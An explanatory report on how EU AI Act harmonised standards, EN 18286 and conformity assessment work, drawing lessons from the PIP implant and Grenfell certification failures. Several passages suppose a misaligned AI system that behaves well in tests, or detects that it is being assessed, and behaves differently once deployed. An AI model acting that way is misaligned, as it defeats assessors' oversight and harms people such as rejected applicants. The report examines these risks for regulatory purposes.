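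The Commission can also write "common specifications" itself. As adopted in 2024, Article 41 allows this if the standards organisations refuse a request, miss the deadline, depart from the request or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. It also requires that the Commission has cited no harmonised standard on the subject and does not expect to cite one within a reasonable period. Common specifications give the same presumption as harmonised standards, but they are less voluntary. A provider that departs from a common specification must justify its own solution as at least equivalent, whereas a provider that ignores a harmonised standard only has to meet the law.

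The standards organisations missed their first deadline for the AI standards in April 2025, so one of the conditions was met. But by July 2025 the Commission had not said it would use this power, according to Pouget and colleagues. Legislators later postponed the high-risk rules instead.

In October 2026, the Commission proposed repealing and replacing the 2012 regulation (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). According to The Brussels Times, the reform would clarify when the Commission can use common specifications and let providers use interim outputs of the standards process to support their claims of conformity. This would help with delays, but providers could rely on documents that have had less scrutiny.

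### A private text that is part of the law

Private organisations write harmonised standards, and for a long time it was unclear whether these standards counted as law. The main ruling on this question is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016). James Elliott, a builder, bought crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the stone damaged the concrete in a building. The Irish High Court found that the stone failed the relevant standard, particularly because of its sulphur content. On appeal, the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it had the power to interpret such a standard.

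The Court held that it did, because a cited harmonised standard "forms part of EU law". A private body drafts the standard, but the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the work, and the standard gains legal effects only through publication. The Court accepted that manufacturers can prove compliance in other ways, but held that the standard still has legal effects.

The Court then held that the presumption exists only to let a product circulate freely in the EU. A national court hearing a dispute about a sales contract does not have to presume that a product is fit for its purpose because it meets the standard. It also does not have to use the standard's own test methods or consider only tests from the time of delivery. In this case, the High Court had relied on tests of stone taken from the finished building.

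By analogy, an employer that buys a defective hiring program could sue the seller and use its own later tests as evidence, even if the program conforms to every cited standard. The analogy isn't perfect, because the Court said the construction law in the case aimed only to remove barriers to trade. The AI Act also aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. But Article 40 doesn't mention contracts, so courts probably wouldn't give its presumption of conformity much more weight in contract disputes.

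The presumption is stricter for governments. In the James Elliott judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union cited an earlier case that Germany had lost because it imposed additional requirements on construction products that harmonised standards already covered. If the same reasoning applies to AI, a member state that considers the AI standards too weak could not require providers to pass a national alignment test before sale. It would have to file a formal objection or act against particular systems after they reach the market.

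Lawyers disagreed about how broadly the "part of EU law" finding applied. The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* reads it as a statement only about the Court's power to answer questions from national courts. This narrow reading became harder to defend on 5 March 2024, when the Court relied on the same finding in a different kind of case, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission.

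Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, two non-profits that campaign for access to public information, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, mainly to protect the standards organisations' commercial interests, including their copyright. A lower EU court upheld the refusal, but the Court of Justice overturned it. The Court reasoned that cited standards are part of EU law and people must be able to read the law, so there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

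Kanevskaia, in *Is it really all about the money?*, calls the decision a landmark, though its practical effects are more modest than that word suggests. It lets people obtain standards by asking the Commission for them, but it does not abolish copyright in standards, as Standards Norway's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* points out, so someone who obtains a copy may not be free to republish it. The Commission now acknowledges in its citation decisions that people can request harmonised standards under the EU's rules on access to documents. Participants at a hearing of the European Economic and Social Committee (2026), an EU advisory body, discussed implementing the Court's rulings as one aim of the wider reform. The hearing's published highlights summarise the case law as requiring standards to be "public, free, and accessible".

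The 2024 judgment concerned cited standards, and the public still sees little of how standards are drafted. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Outside researchers with access to the final text can check whether a standard's tests could detect a misaligned system, and access to the drafts would let them object before the Commission cites the standard.

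### Systems that comply and are still dangerous

Conformity with the AI Act does not guarantee safety. Article 82 applies when a market surveillance authority examines a high-risk AI system and finds that it complies with the Act but still presents a risk to people's health or safety, to fundamental rights or to another public interest. The authority must then order the provider, or another company responsible for the system, to take all appropriate measures to remove the risk. The company must correct every affected system it has supplied in the EU. The authority informs the Commission and the other member states, and the Commission decides whether the measure was justified.

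The presumption of conformity does not protect the provider here, because the authority accepts that the system complies, but the authority still needs evidence of a risk. The Act takes its definition of risk from the general EU regulation on market surveillance, under which a product presents a risk if its potential for harm goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose or in foreseeable use. Because the definition covers potential harm, the authority does not have to wait until somebody gets hurt.

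Decision 768/2008, the template for EU product laws, has a clause granting a very similar power, so EU legislators did not invent this one because of doubts about AI. In adopting that clause, they accepted that a product can meet all the written requirements and still be dangerous, perhaps because of a hazard nobody had thought of.

With AI, the gap between conformity and safety may be wider, because Article 9 may not cover a serious risk that nobody yet knows how to reduce. An authority that thinks the provider was wrong to accept a risk could argue that the system breaches Article 9, and if it succeeds, the provider may face a fine. Under Article 82, the authority can only require that the risk be removed, because there is no breach to punish.

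Article 82 could be useful against a misaligned system that has passed every test in the cited standards. Suppose the hiring program behaves well in tests but ranks real applicants by a rule its developers never intended. The authority would have to notice this behaviour and show that it is harmful, but would not have to identify a requirement that the program breaches. Its first chance to do so would usually come after the program had gone on sale. If nobody understood the cause, the only reliable way to remove the risk might be to stop using the program.

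The power covers only high-risk AI systems, so it would not reach most software-writing agents, however autonomous they are.

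## What do the AI Act standards require so far?

The first standard the Commission has cited for the AI Act, EN 18286, covers how a provider runs its company. The standards for AI systems themselves, including their data, security and accuracy, were still drafts in July 2026. One committee, JTC 21, is writing all of them.

### Requests and missed deadlines

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. The Commission first formally requested standards in May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, so the experts had to start on the technical detail before the wording was final. In June 2025 the Commission replaced that request with one based on the adopted text. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists the ten areas in which it requested standards: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness,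 cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen EU officials reviewed all the drafts. The European Commission later told the European Ombudsman that they found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, scope and structure, and with how the standards fitted together. The last problem may help explain the delays, because a change to one draft can force changes to others. A bias standard, for example, depends on what the dataset standard requires and on how the risk management standard defines a risk.

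In April 2025, the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8* warned of delays but still predicted that drafts would go out for public consultation one after another over the summer. By mid-October, the public enquiry on EN 18286, which became the first of the standards to be ready, had not begun.

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC then adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures, aimed at making the standards available by the end of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups that had been writing those drafts would receive them for information and final comments. The boards also decided that a draft with a positive result in the public enquiry could skip the final vote. According to CEN and CENELEC, the committee would then address any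 enquiry comments in the next version of the standard.

There are obvious objections to both measures. Without the usual revision and vote after the enquiry, the committee could publish a test even if a consumer group had pointed out that it was too weak, and then return to the comment in the second edition. Meanwhile, the first edition might already give providers a presumption of conformity. The small drafting group moves decisions away from the larger working groups, where charities and trade unions have seats.

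CEN and CENELEC answer that the measures are temporary, that the working groups still see each draft, and that the enquiry remains open to everyone. This is a reasonable defence of the drafting group but a less convincing one of the skipped vote, because an open enquiry is not much use to people whose comments cannot affect the text. The Commission could still refuse to cite a weak standard, but that would cause the delay the boards wanted to avoid.

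Because the standards were delayed, the Commission also proposed that the high-risk rules should start to apply only when standards and other support were available, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). Legislators chose fixed dates instead, the first of which is 2 December 2027. In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans at that stage to write common specifications, though it might issue guidance to fill gaps.

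There is probably enough time left for the most important standards. The Commission cited EN 18286 about three months after its adoption. At that pace, the Commission could cite a standard adopted as late as August 2027 before the first rules apply, but providers would then have only a few weeks to use it.

### EN 18286: what a company must do

The Commission cited EN 18286 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026), a report on a Spanish engineering website, dates the Commission's public announcement to 19 October.

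EN 18286 sets out how AI providers in any sector should build a quality management system. Providers must establish, implement, maintain and continually improve the system, according to *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026), from BSI, the British standards body.

Its subjects come from Article 17 of the AI Act. For the recruitment company with the program that ranks job applicants, the main tasks would be roughly these:

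- Write a strategy for complying with the Act, including a procedure for managing changes to the program.
- Decide how engineers design the program, who verifies the design, and which tests they run before, during and after development.
- List the technical standards the company applies, and explain how it meets any legal requirement that they do not fully cover.
- Set procedures for collecting, labelling, storing and retaining applicants' data.
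- Run a risk management process, monitor the program after sale, and report serious incidents to the authorities.
- Keep records, secure the necessary staff and supplies, and specify which managers and employees are responsible for each task.

An auditor can check all of this fairly easily by asking for the test plan, picking a month, and seeing whether the engineers ran that month's tests and somebody reviewed the results. She would not necessarily learn whether the program ranks people fairly, because the company could faithfully follow a poor test plan. She would need to know a good deal about hiring software to recognise that the plan is poor.

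Good procedures can still prevent some failures. If the company builds its program on another developer's model, a sensible change procedure would require its engineers to repeat the tests whenever the developer updates the model. If something goes wrong after sale, the records can help an authority find out what the company knew and when. CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) goes further by promising consumers "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI". Those safeguards depend on how well a company's procedures work, and having procedures does not show that they work well.

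Annex ZA of EN 18286 matches the standard's clauses to Article 17 of the Act, but not to Articles 8 to 15, which set the requirements for the AI system itself. The standard also discusses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity, but only as subjects for which a company needs a procedure. The recruitment company therefore can't use EN 18286 to show that its training data represent the applicants or that its system's accuracy is appropriate.

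### The presumption that may not exist

The legal effect of EN 18286 is uncertain even for Article 17, which is in Section 3, because the first paragraph of Article 40 names only Section 2.

The Commission has for some time acted as if the presumption of conformity extended beyond Section 2. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it described its 2025 request as covering Articles 17 and 43, among others. Article 43, on conformity assessment, is in Section 5, so even the Omnibus's added reference to Sections 2 and 3 does not cover it. A standard on conformity assessment may therefore provide useful guidance but no presumption of conformity.

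The practical consequences for EN 18286 are probably small. If a court ruled that the standard gives no presumption of conformity, a provider that had followed it would still have a well-documented quality system to show the authorities. The only loss would be that the authority no longer bears the burden of proof.

EN 18286 also fits poorly with the Commission's own criteria for citing standards. The Commission plans to use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC for its final review of the AI standards. According to the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and able to demonstrate compliance objectively. Its requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. EN 18286 is the first standard cited under a product-safety law for AI, yet it is almost entirely about the company.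 The Commission has a good reason for this, since Article 17 itself regulates the company.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

The Commission generally prefers to use existing international standards, and CEN can adopt an ISO standard in full as a European one. ISO/IEC 42001 was the natural candidate for Article 17, but the Commission found that it differs fundamentally from the Act in what "risk" means and in the purpose of its management system.

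In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and is concerned with harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The two definitions can lead to different decisions. If the recruitment company's program wrongly rejects older applicants who never find out why, the company may lose no customers and face no lawsuits. The risk to its objectives is then small, even though the applicants could be badly harmed.

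The gap is narrower than this example suggests, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess how their AI systems affect individuals and society. But organisations can largely set their own objectives and choose which of the standard's listed controls to apply, as long as they justify any they leave out. An Article 17 system must ensure compliance with the Act, so a provider cannot drop a legal requirement because it does not suit the company's goals. A company already certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can probably reuse many of its procedures for EN 18286, though it would have to rework its treatment of risk.

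### Process or result?

A process standard specifies what a company must do, and a performance standard specifies what its product must achieve. The toy standard's cylinder test is a performance standard because it checks only whether the loose wheel fits inside the cylinder, regardless of how the manufacturer designed the car. EN 18286 is a process standard. One way to identify a performance standard is to ask whether an assessor could fail the product using only the product and the standard.

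Other standards specify how to measure something but set no pass mark. For instance, a standard could define exactly how to count a camera system's false matches without setting a maximum. This makes competing products comparable, which is valuable, but somebody else still has to decide what is good enough.

Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's official standards portal, reports 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 under development as of July 2026. Some of the published documents have little to do with the high-risk requirements, such as one that sets competence requirements for professional AI ethicists. The table classifies EN 18286 and the main drafts based on their titles and the legal requirements behind them, so some entries could change in light of the final texts. "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

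| Standard | What an assessor could check | Type |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286: quality management | The company's procedures and records | Process |
| prEN 18228: risk management | How the provider finds, estimates and reduces risks | Process |
| prEN 18229-1: logging | Whether the system records the right events | Result |
| prEN 18229-2: transparency | Whether deployers get the information they need | Result, mostly about documents |
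| prEN 18229-3: human oversight | Whether people can monitor and stop the system | Result, if the standard demands a trial |
| prEN 18281: accurate computer vision | How the provider measured errors | Measurement |
| prEN 18282: cybersecurity | Defences, and perhaps resistance to test attacks | Process and result |
| prEN 18283: bias | How the provider measured bias and responded to it | Measurement and process |
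| prEN 18284: datasets | How the provider manages data, and the data's properties | Process and result |
| prEN 18285: conformity assessment | How the assessment itself proceeds | Process |

All of these except EN 18286 were still under development in July 2026. CEN and CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reported that the draft on risk management would soon follow EN 18286 into public enquiry, and that the committee hoped to publish the remaining standards shortly afterwards.

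### What the drafts have to settle

**Risk management.** Article 9 lets the provider judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so prEN 18228 could do most good by limiting that freedom. It could require the provider to justify its criteria and to involve someone independent of the development team. These are procedural rules, but they would make it harder for a company to approve a product just because it had already spent money on it. The committee is also preparing a checklist for risk management and a document on assessing effects on fundamental rights. Both are technical reports, which offer guidance rather than binding requirements.

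**Logging.** Logging is the easiest of the requirements to turn into a test. An assessor can run the system, trigger an event it should record, and check the log for the entry. Deciding which events matter is harder. A hiring program could log every score but not the version of the model that produced it, which an investigator would need if applicants' scores changed overnight. ISO is writing a standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which the European committee could draw on.

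The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, could require only a stop button and a clear display, or it could require a trial with planted mistakes, which Article 14 does not prescribe. A trial would make the standard much more expensive to follow because the provider would have to recruit typical users and watch them work.

The Commission requested standards on accuracy and robustness, but Luxembourg's list of major projects contains no general draft on either. Part 2 of the 18229 series was originally meant to cover them but is now listed as covering transparency, so the committee seems to have rearranged the series. The list does include prEN 18281, on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision systems. A separate project, ISO/IEC 23282, covers evaluation methods for systems that process language.

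A method of this kind would help the stadium in the earlier example. Two camera makers could both claim one false match per million comparisons, even if one tested with passport photographs and the other with blurred pictures of a moving crowd. If both had to use the same method, the stadium could compare their results.

Robustness is the most relevant of these subjects to alignment, but no title on the list mentions a system's goals or whether it behaves differently when unobserved. The committee could perhaps include tests for this in a general robustness standard.

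**Cybersecurity.** Article 15 also covers attacks specific to AI, such as inputs crafted to make a model err. A draft such as prEN 18282 can require a provider to have defences against each kind of attack, or to carry out the attacks and report how often they succeed. The second approach gives an assessor a measured success rate, but only for the attacks the testers tried. A fixed list of test attacks would also go out of date as attackers improve.

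**Datasets.** The title of prEN 18284 refers to both quality and governance. Governance concerns process, including who chose the data, where the data came from and who checked them. Quality is partly measurable. For example, an assessor can count missing entries, or compare the share of nurses over fifty in the data with their share in the Finnish workforce. Someone must first decide which characteristics to compare, and a standard for every sector could not list them all.

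The draft on bias, prEN 18283, covers "concepts, measures and requirements", and the choice of measure can decide whether a system passes. For example, if 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified, a program that shortlists exactly the qualified people makes no errors for either group. It is perfectly fair by a measure that compares error rates, but has a gap of 20 percentage points by one that compares shortlisting rates.

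To close that gap while still shortlisting 100 people, the program would have to pick 50 from each group. It would then reject ten qualified men and shortlist ten unqualified women, so it would fail the error-rate measure. No program can satisfy both measures here, because the groups differ in how many people are qualified. The definition of "qualified" may also rest on a biased test. A standard could prescribe one measure, which would be wrong for some uses, or it could let the provider choose and explain its choice, which would make bias another requirement about process.

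**Conformity assessment.** The remaining draft, prEN 18285, is a framework for conformity assessment. It could make assessments more consistent, for example by specifying how much evidence an assessor should examine, but it could not make up for the lack of a pass mark in the other standards.

### What the Joint Research Centre wanted

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, said in advance that good AI Act standards should address risks to people, focus on AI systems and products, set clear and sufficiently prescriptive requirements, work across sectors, reflect the state of the art, and fit together as a set.

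EN 18286 does well on some of these points. It works across sectors, and the committee designed it as part of a larger set. CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it one of the first building blocks for standards on risk management, cybersecurity, logging and other areas. However, the standard does badly on product focus. In February 2025, the Commission's reviewers criticised the drafts on two other points, their level of detail and how they fitted together. The later versions may be better.

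The wish for standards that cover many uses also conflicts with the wish for numerical thresholds. A standard that covers lung scans, loan applications and stadium cameras can hardly set one accuracy threshold for all of them. The more uses a standard has to cover, the more the committee will tend to write "choose a suitable threshold and justify it", which is a rule about process. Narrower standards could set a threshold for each use, but the committee would have to write many more of them, and it has struggled to finish its current ones.

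### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the committee. It asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, meeting minutes and working documents. It also wanted consultants to disclose which clients they represent. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry that September, asking the Commission to answer detailed questions and hand over documents for inspection (Anjinho, 2025).

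The Commission replied that it holds no official statistics on who the experts work for. It pointed to a questionnaire from March 2025, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is weak evidence against the complaint, because an "independent" expert may be a consultant for a technology company, which is the kind of link the campaigners wanted disclosed. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, and a code of conduct restricts what participants can reveal about one another, so outsiders can't check the campaigners' claim or the Commission's answer.

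A headcount would not show who has influence anyway, because some experts can spend far more time on the work than others. In its slides for a CEN and CENELEC (2026) event in January, the European Trade Union Confederation complained that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part. The confederation can influence votes only through the 34 national members, and it does not have an expert in each of them. It has a right to give an opinion on a draft, which it describes as "nice to have" but with "limited teeth".

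Some of these groups nevertheless hold important positions. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. The trade union confederation chairs the group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. EU grants pay for much of this. ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year on average for standards work on all subjects, and the trade union confederation receives €366,000. This support makes it harder to describe the committee as simply an industry group, though a large AI developer can easily spend more.

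The Commission also defended industry's role, arguing that companies have the technical knowledge the committee needs and are the main users of the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory had suggested rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that such a rule would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. That is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest, but not to requiring experts to disclose them. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would first have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

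The dispute over documents was about whether the Court of Justice's 2024 ruling that people must have access to cited standards also covers drafts and minutes. The Commission argued that it does not, because these documents have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, noted in a letter dated 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), that the Court had taken no position on documents from the drafting process. She asked for a meeting to find out what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness.

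European Ombudsman Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. Seven Commission officials observe the committee, including five from the AI Office unit that supervises how the Act is applied. However, Anjinho made several suggestions and encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

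The suggestions do not bind the Commission, and the Ombudsman has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations. The Commission has some influence over them through its grants and requests. In its current request, it requires them to report every six months on how they involve small companies and civil society. In a future request, it could perhaps also ask them to publish the experts' employers and clients.

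## How well has CE certification kept dangerous products off the market?

It is hard to say how often CE-marked products turn out to be dangerous, because authorities mostly inspect companies and products they already have reason to worry about. We can learn more from the big failures, because investigators and courts have worked out how they happened. The best-documented failure involved silicone breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which a notified body had audited for more than twelve years.

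### The PIP breast implants

Jean-Claude Mas founded PIP in 1991, and the company sold silicone implants in 71 countries. It needed a certificate from a notified body and chose TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, which assessed it under full quality assurance, the medical counterpart of module H. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class in 2003, TÜV Rheinland also had to examine the design file.

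*Situation update on checking procedures performed by the health authorities* (2012), from Afssaps, the French agency then responsible for medical devices, lists twelve TÜV audits between July 1997 and January 2010. TÜV granted or maintained the certificate after each one. The last audit took place seven weeks before the fraud came to light.

PIP declared in its design file that it filled the implants with medical-grade gel from NuSil, but nearly all the gel it used failed to meet the specification, and much of it was made from cheap industrial silicone. TÜV's auditors were checking the quality system, so they read procedures and production records. They announced their visits, and PIP hid the undeclared raw materials and showed them batch files and manufacturing instructions for the declared gel. A laboratory analysis of a few finished implants would probably have exposed the substitution.

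PIP's accounts, which the auditors had access to, could also have exposed the fraud. In *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, noted that the company's recorded purchases of authorised gel were too small for the number of implants it made, and that it bought none at all in 2004. PIP sold about 13,000 silicone implants in France alone that year, by Afssaps' figures.

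Two outsiders prompted the discovery. From 2008 a surgeon in Marseille kept reporting early ruptures, and in November 2009 an expert who advised Afssaps forwarded photographs of containers of a different raw material. Afssaps sent an inspector and a device expert to the factory on 16 March 2010. According to *The great French breast implant scandal*, by Sage, Huet and Rosnoblet, they found six discarded containers of industrial silicone along an outside wall. Afssaps banned the implants on 29 March.

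Public inspectors from Afssaps, like the private auditors, missed the fraud when they inspected the same factory in June 2001. They noticed only NuSil gel in the implants. They found one batch with the wrong mixing ratio, accepted PIP's explanation of a weighing error, and did not return for almost nine years. They announced even their 2010 visit five days ahead, but by then they had a suspicion to follow up, and one of them had received a photograph of the containers the day before.

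Protard and Lough (2021), in *French court orders damages for victims of PIP breast implant scandal*, put the number of women affected at more than 300,000, while NDTV's *German Safety Firm Held Liable Over French Breast Implant Scandal* (2021) gives about 400,000, most of them in Latin America. About 30,000 lived in France. By the end of 2012, 14,990 of them had had their implants removed and 5,048 had suffered at least one implant failure, according to Afssaps' successor, ANSM (2013). France's cancer institute found no higher risk of cancer than with other brands, but the gel irritated tissue and its composition varied from batch to batch.

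### What the notified body had to do

Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the fraud. The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, what a notified body has to check. It answered in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), usually called *Schmitt*.

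The Court held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But it must be alert, and if evidence suggests that a device may not meet the requirements, it must take all the steps necessary to establish whether the device can keep its certificate. The Court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but it left national law to decide when a patient can claim damages from a negligent body.

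The weakness of this rule is that an auditor who looks at less will find less evidence. French courts have partly addressed this by asking what the auditors could see in the papers they already had. In February 2021 an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence ruled that TÜV should have noticed "the obvious discrepancy" between the gel PIP bought and the implants it made, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). The Cour de cassation agreed in 2023 that the purchases were a warning sign, and found that, together with repeated problems with sterilisation and complaint handling, they justified an unannounced visit.

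TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) argues that PIP deceived everybody, including the health authorities, that criminal courts have recognised TÜV as a victim of the fraud, and that TÜV's job was to verify procedures, not to test finished products. The last point fairly describes the job as the law then defined it, but TÜV could have been careless even though it was deceived.

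The threat of damages has been slow to take effect. A court in Toulon first held TÜV liable in 2013 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021). In 2023 the Cour de cassation overturned parts of several appeal rulings and sent the dispute to another court, in Lyon. The Cour de cassation ruled twice more in 2024 that the certifier could be liable, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*.

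*Schmitt* interpreted the old medical device directive, so it does not settle what an AI notified body must do. But a court could easily read the AI Act the same way, since Annex VII doesn't require unannounced visits either.

### Papers in place of products

Whereas PIP's papers were false, a Dutch television reporter, Jet Schouten, tested what would happen if an application disclosed the product's dangers. She photographed the net from a bag of mandarins and applied to sell it as transvaginal mesh, an implant that supports organs after a prolapse. Her file cited a fake review of the medical literature. According to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), it also said that 30 percent of the women who received the mesh would be permanently injured.

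Schouten approached three notified bodies. One of them, in Austria, saw "no problem" with the product in 2015, according to The Medical Republic's *Are we all just medical implant guinea pigs?* The BMJ reports that the stunt inspired the Implant Files, a 2018 investigation by 252 journalists in 36 countries.

The fruit net never got a CE mark, although people sometimes retell the story as if it did. Industry replied, in Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *La réplique des fabricants*, that no notified body ever issued a certificate, because Schouten broke off the process. A later stage might well have stopped her, since there was no factory to inspect. We also can't infer from three conversations arranged by a journalist how often notified bodies approve bad devices. Still, an assessor who had read the file with any care should have stopped at the injury rate.

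Nearly the same failure could happen with AI, because a notified body can review a provider's test reports without running the system. The provider of a CV-sorting program could submit a flawless file about a version it no longer sells, much as PIP submitted a file about a gel it hardly used.

Checking the product itself is easier for software than for implants, though. Cutting open an implant destroys it, whereas an assessor can easily copy a program and run it through a million test cases. The assessor can also detect a swap immediately by comparing the digital fingerprints of the assessed model and the one in use. Neither check helps much if the same model behaves differently during assessment than in use.

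### Tests that the product was built to pass

In June 2017 a fire spread through combustible cladding on Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. The public inquiry examined British certificates issued outside the CE system, but the relationship between manufacturer, test house and certifier was much the same as under CE. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, *Phase 2 Report*, published in September 2024, calls such certificates "a powerful marketing tool".

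Celotex made the insulation, and to sell it for buildings over 18 metres tall, the company needed a complete wall containing it to pass a large fire test. In 2014 Celotex put two sets of fire-resistant boards in critical positions in the test wall to make sure it passed. The Building Research Establishment, which ran the test, was complicit, and the test report left out the boards, according to the Inquiry's findings as quoted by The Independent. Celotex then advertised the insulation as acceptable for tall buildings.

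Builders assumed that a pass meant more than it would have, even if it had been honest. The test applied to one complete wall and did not classify the individual products in it, so a builder who combined the same insulation with different panels had a wall that nobody had tested.

According to Global Insulation's *Final report on Grenfell Tower fire released*, Arconic's cladding panels were extremely dangerous when folded into a box-like shape called a cassette, and the company hid very poor fire test results from the public and the certifiers. A certifier that relies on the manufacturer for test results sees only the ones the manufacturer chooses to share.

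Each of these tricks has a counterpart in AI. A provider could run an evaluation twenty times and report the best result. It could test its system with a filter that it later removes to save money, which is roughly what Celotex did with the boards. A certificate for one combination of model, instructions and filters is weak evidence of how the same model will behave in another product. If the system detects that it is being tested, the result can be misleading even when the provider is honest.

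### Assessors who need customers

Manufacturers can switch notified bodies, so assessors have a commercial reason to be accommodating, though it is hard to prove that this reason decided any particular case. The Cour de cassation found that auditors from TÜV's French sister company, working as a subcontractor, had played down the problems they recorded at PIP and recommended keeping the certificate. It also found that the subcontractor had grown steadily closer to PIP. The judgment's summary does not attribute this to fees, and years of friendly visits could have had the same effect.

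The Grenfell evidence is more direct. The British Board of Agrément, a private certification body, had "an inappropriate desire to please its customers" and accepted misleading wording that manufacturers proposed for their own certificates, according to The Construction Index's *Grenfell conclusions*. The Inquiry accepted that two manufacturers had deceived the Board, but thought they could not have succeeded if the Board had maintained robust processes.

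The same incentive will exist wherever an AI provider chooses and pays its notified body. It may well be stronger, because a handful of large developers could account for much of an assessor's income. Internal control, which applies to most Annex III uses, doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because the provider assesses its own system.

### Few inspectors and few reports

Under the New Approach, checks after sale are supposed to catch what assessment misses. France had between five and nine full-time device inspectors each year from 2000 to 2011 to cover nearly two million devices and several thousand companies. They carried out 92 inspections in 2011, their busiest year, and at that rate would have needed decades to visit every company once.

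With so few inspectors, Afssaps depended on reports from doctors, which gave almost no warning. By the end of 2009, doctors had reported 78 ruptures among about 73,000 PIP silicone implants sold in France, or 0.11 percent. One competitor had a slightly higher rate. PIP's own reports brought the total to 448, or 0.61 percent, but Afssaps left them out of its comparison because most other manufacturers reported nothing. It treated the difference as a sign that PIP was over-reporting.

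In the later French figures, 5,048 of about 30,000 women, or one in six, had a failed implant. These figures are not exactly comparable with the earlier ones, because they count women instead of implants, cover three more years, and include silent ruptures that surgeons found when removing implants as a precaution. But many of the ruptures that doctors reported after the ban had happened in 2008 and 2009. The Marseille surgeon had emailed his concerns to Afssaps in November 2008 and received an answer in March 2010. Afssaps could not rely on TÜV's audit reports either, because the law did not require TÜV to send them.

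After the scandal, Afssaps inspected the other companies that made or distributed silicone breast implants for the French market. Two of the six manufacturers received formal notices to comply, and a third faced a draft ban-type decision for making major changes without telling its notified body. All three kept their implants on the market after promising corrections. Half is a worrying share for products in the highest risk class, but the figure covers only six makers of one product, and some of the faults concerned paperwork. Selective sampling is less of a concern, since Afssaps set out to visit every company it could identify.

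Most figures from market surveillance have the opposite weakness. They cover more products, but inspectors choose those products because of complaints, past offences or a cheap and suspicious appearance. Inspectors generally do the same in joint European campaigns on self-declared goods such as toys and electrical equipment. If they pick 100 dubious chargers and 60 fail, buyers can't infer that 60 percent of chargers in the shops are unsafe. At the 2024 rate, checks across the EU amount to roughly 46,000 products. Choosing even a small part of them at random would be enough for a reliable estimate.

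Weak surveillance is probably the failure that would get worse with AI. A ruptured implant eventually shows up on a scan, and a doctor can link it to a brand, but an applicant whom a program wrongly rejected usually sees only the rejection email. Logs can be used to reconstruct such decisions later, but someone must first suspect an error.

### The price of stricter checks

In 2017 the EU replaced its medical device directives with a much stricter regulation. Notified bodies must now make unannounced visits at least once every five years and test samples of the devices, both of which *Schmitt* had found to be optional. Every notified body also had to reapply for designation under tougher criteria.

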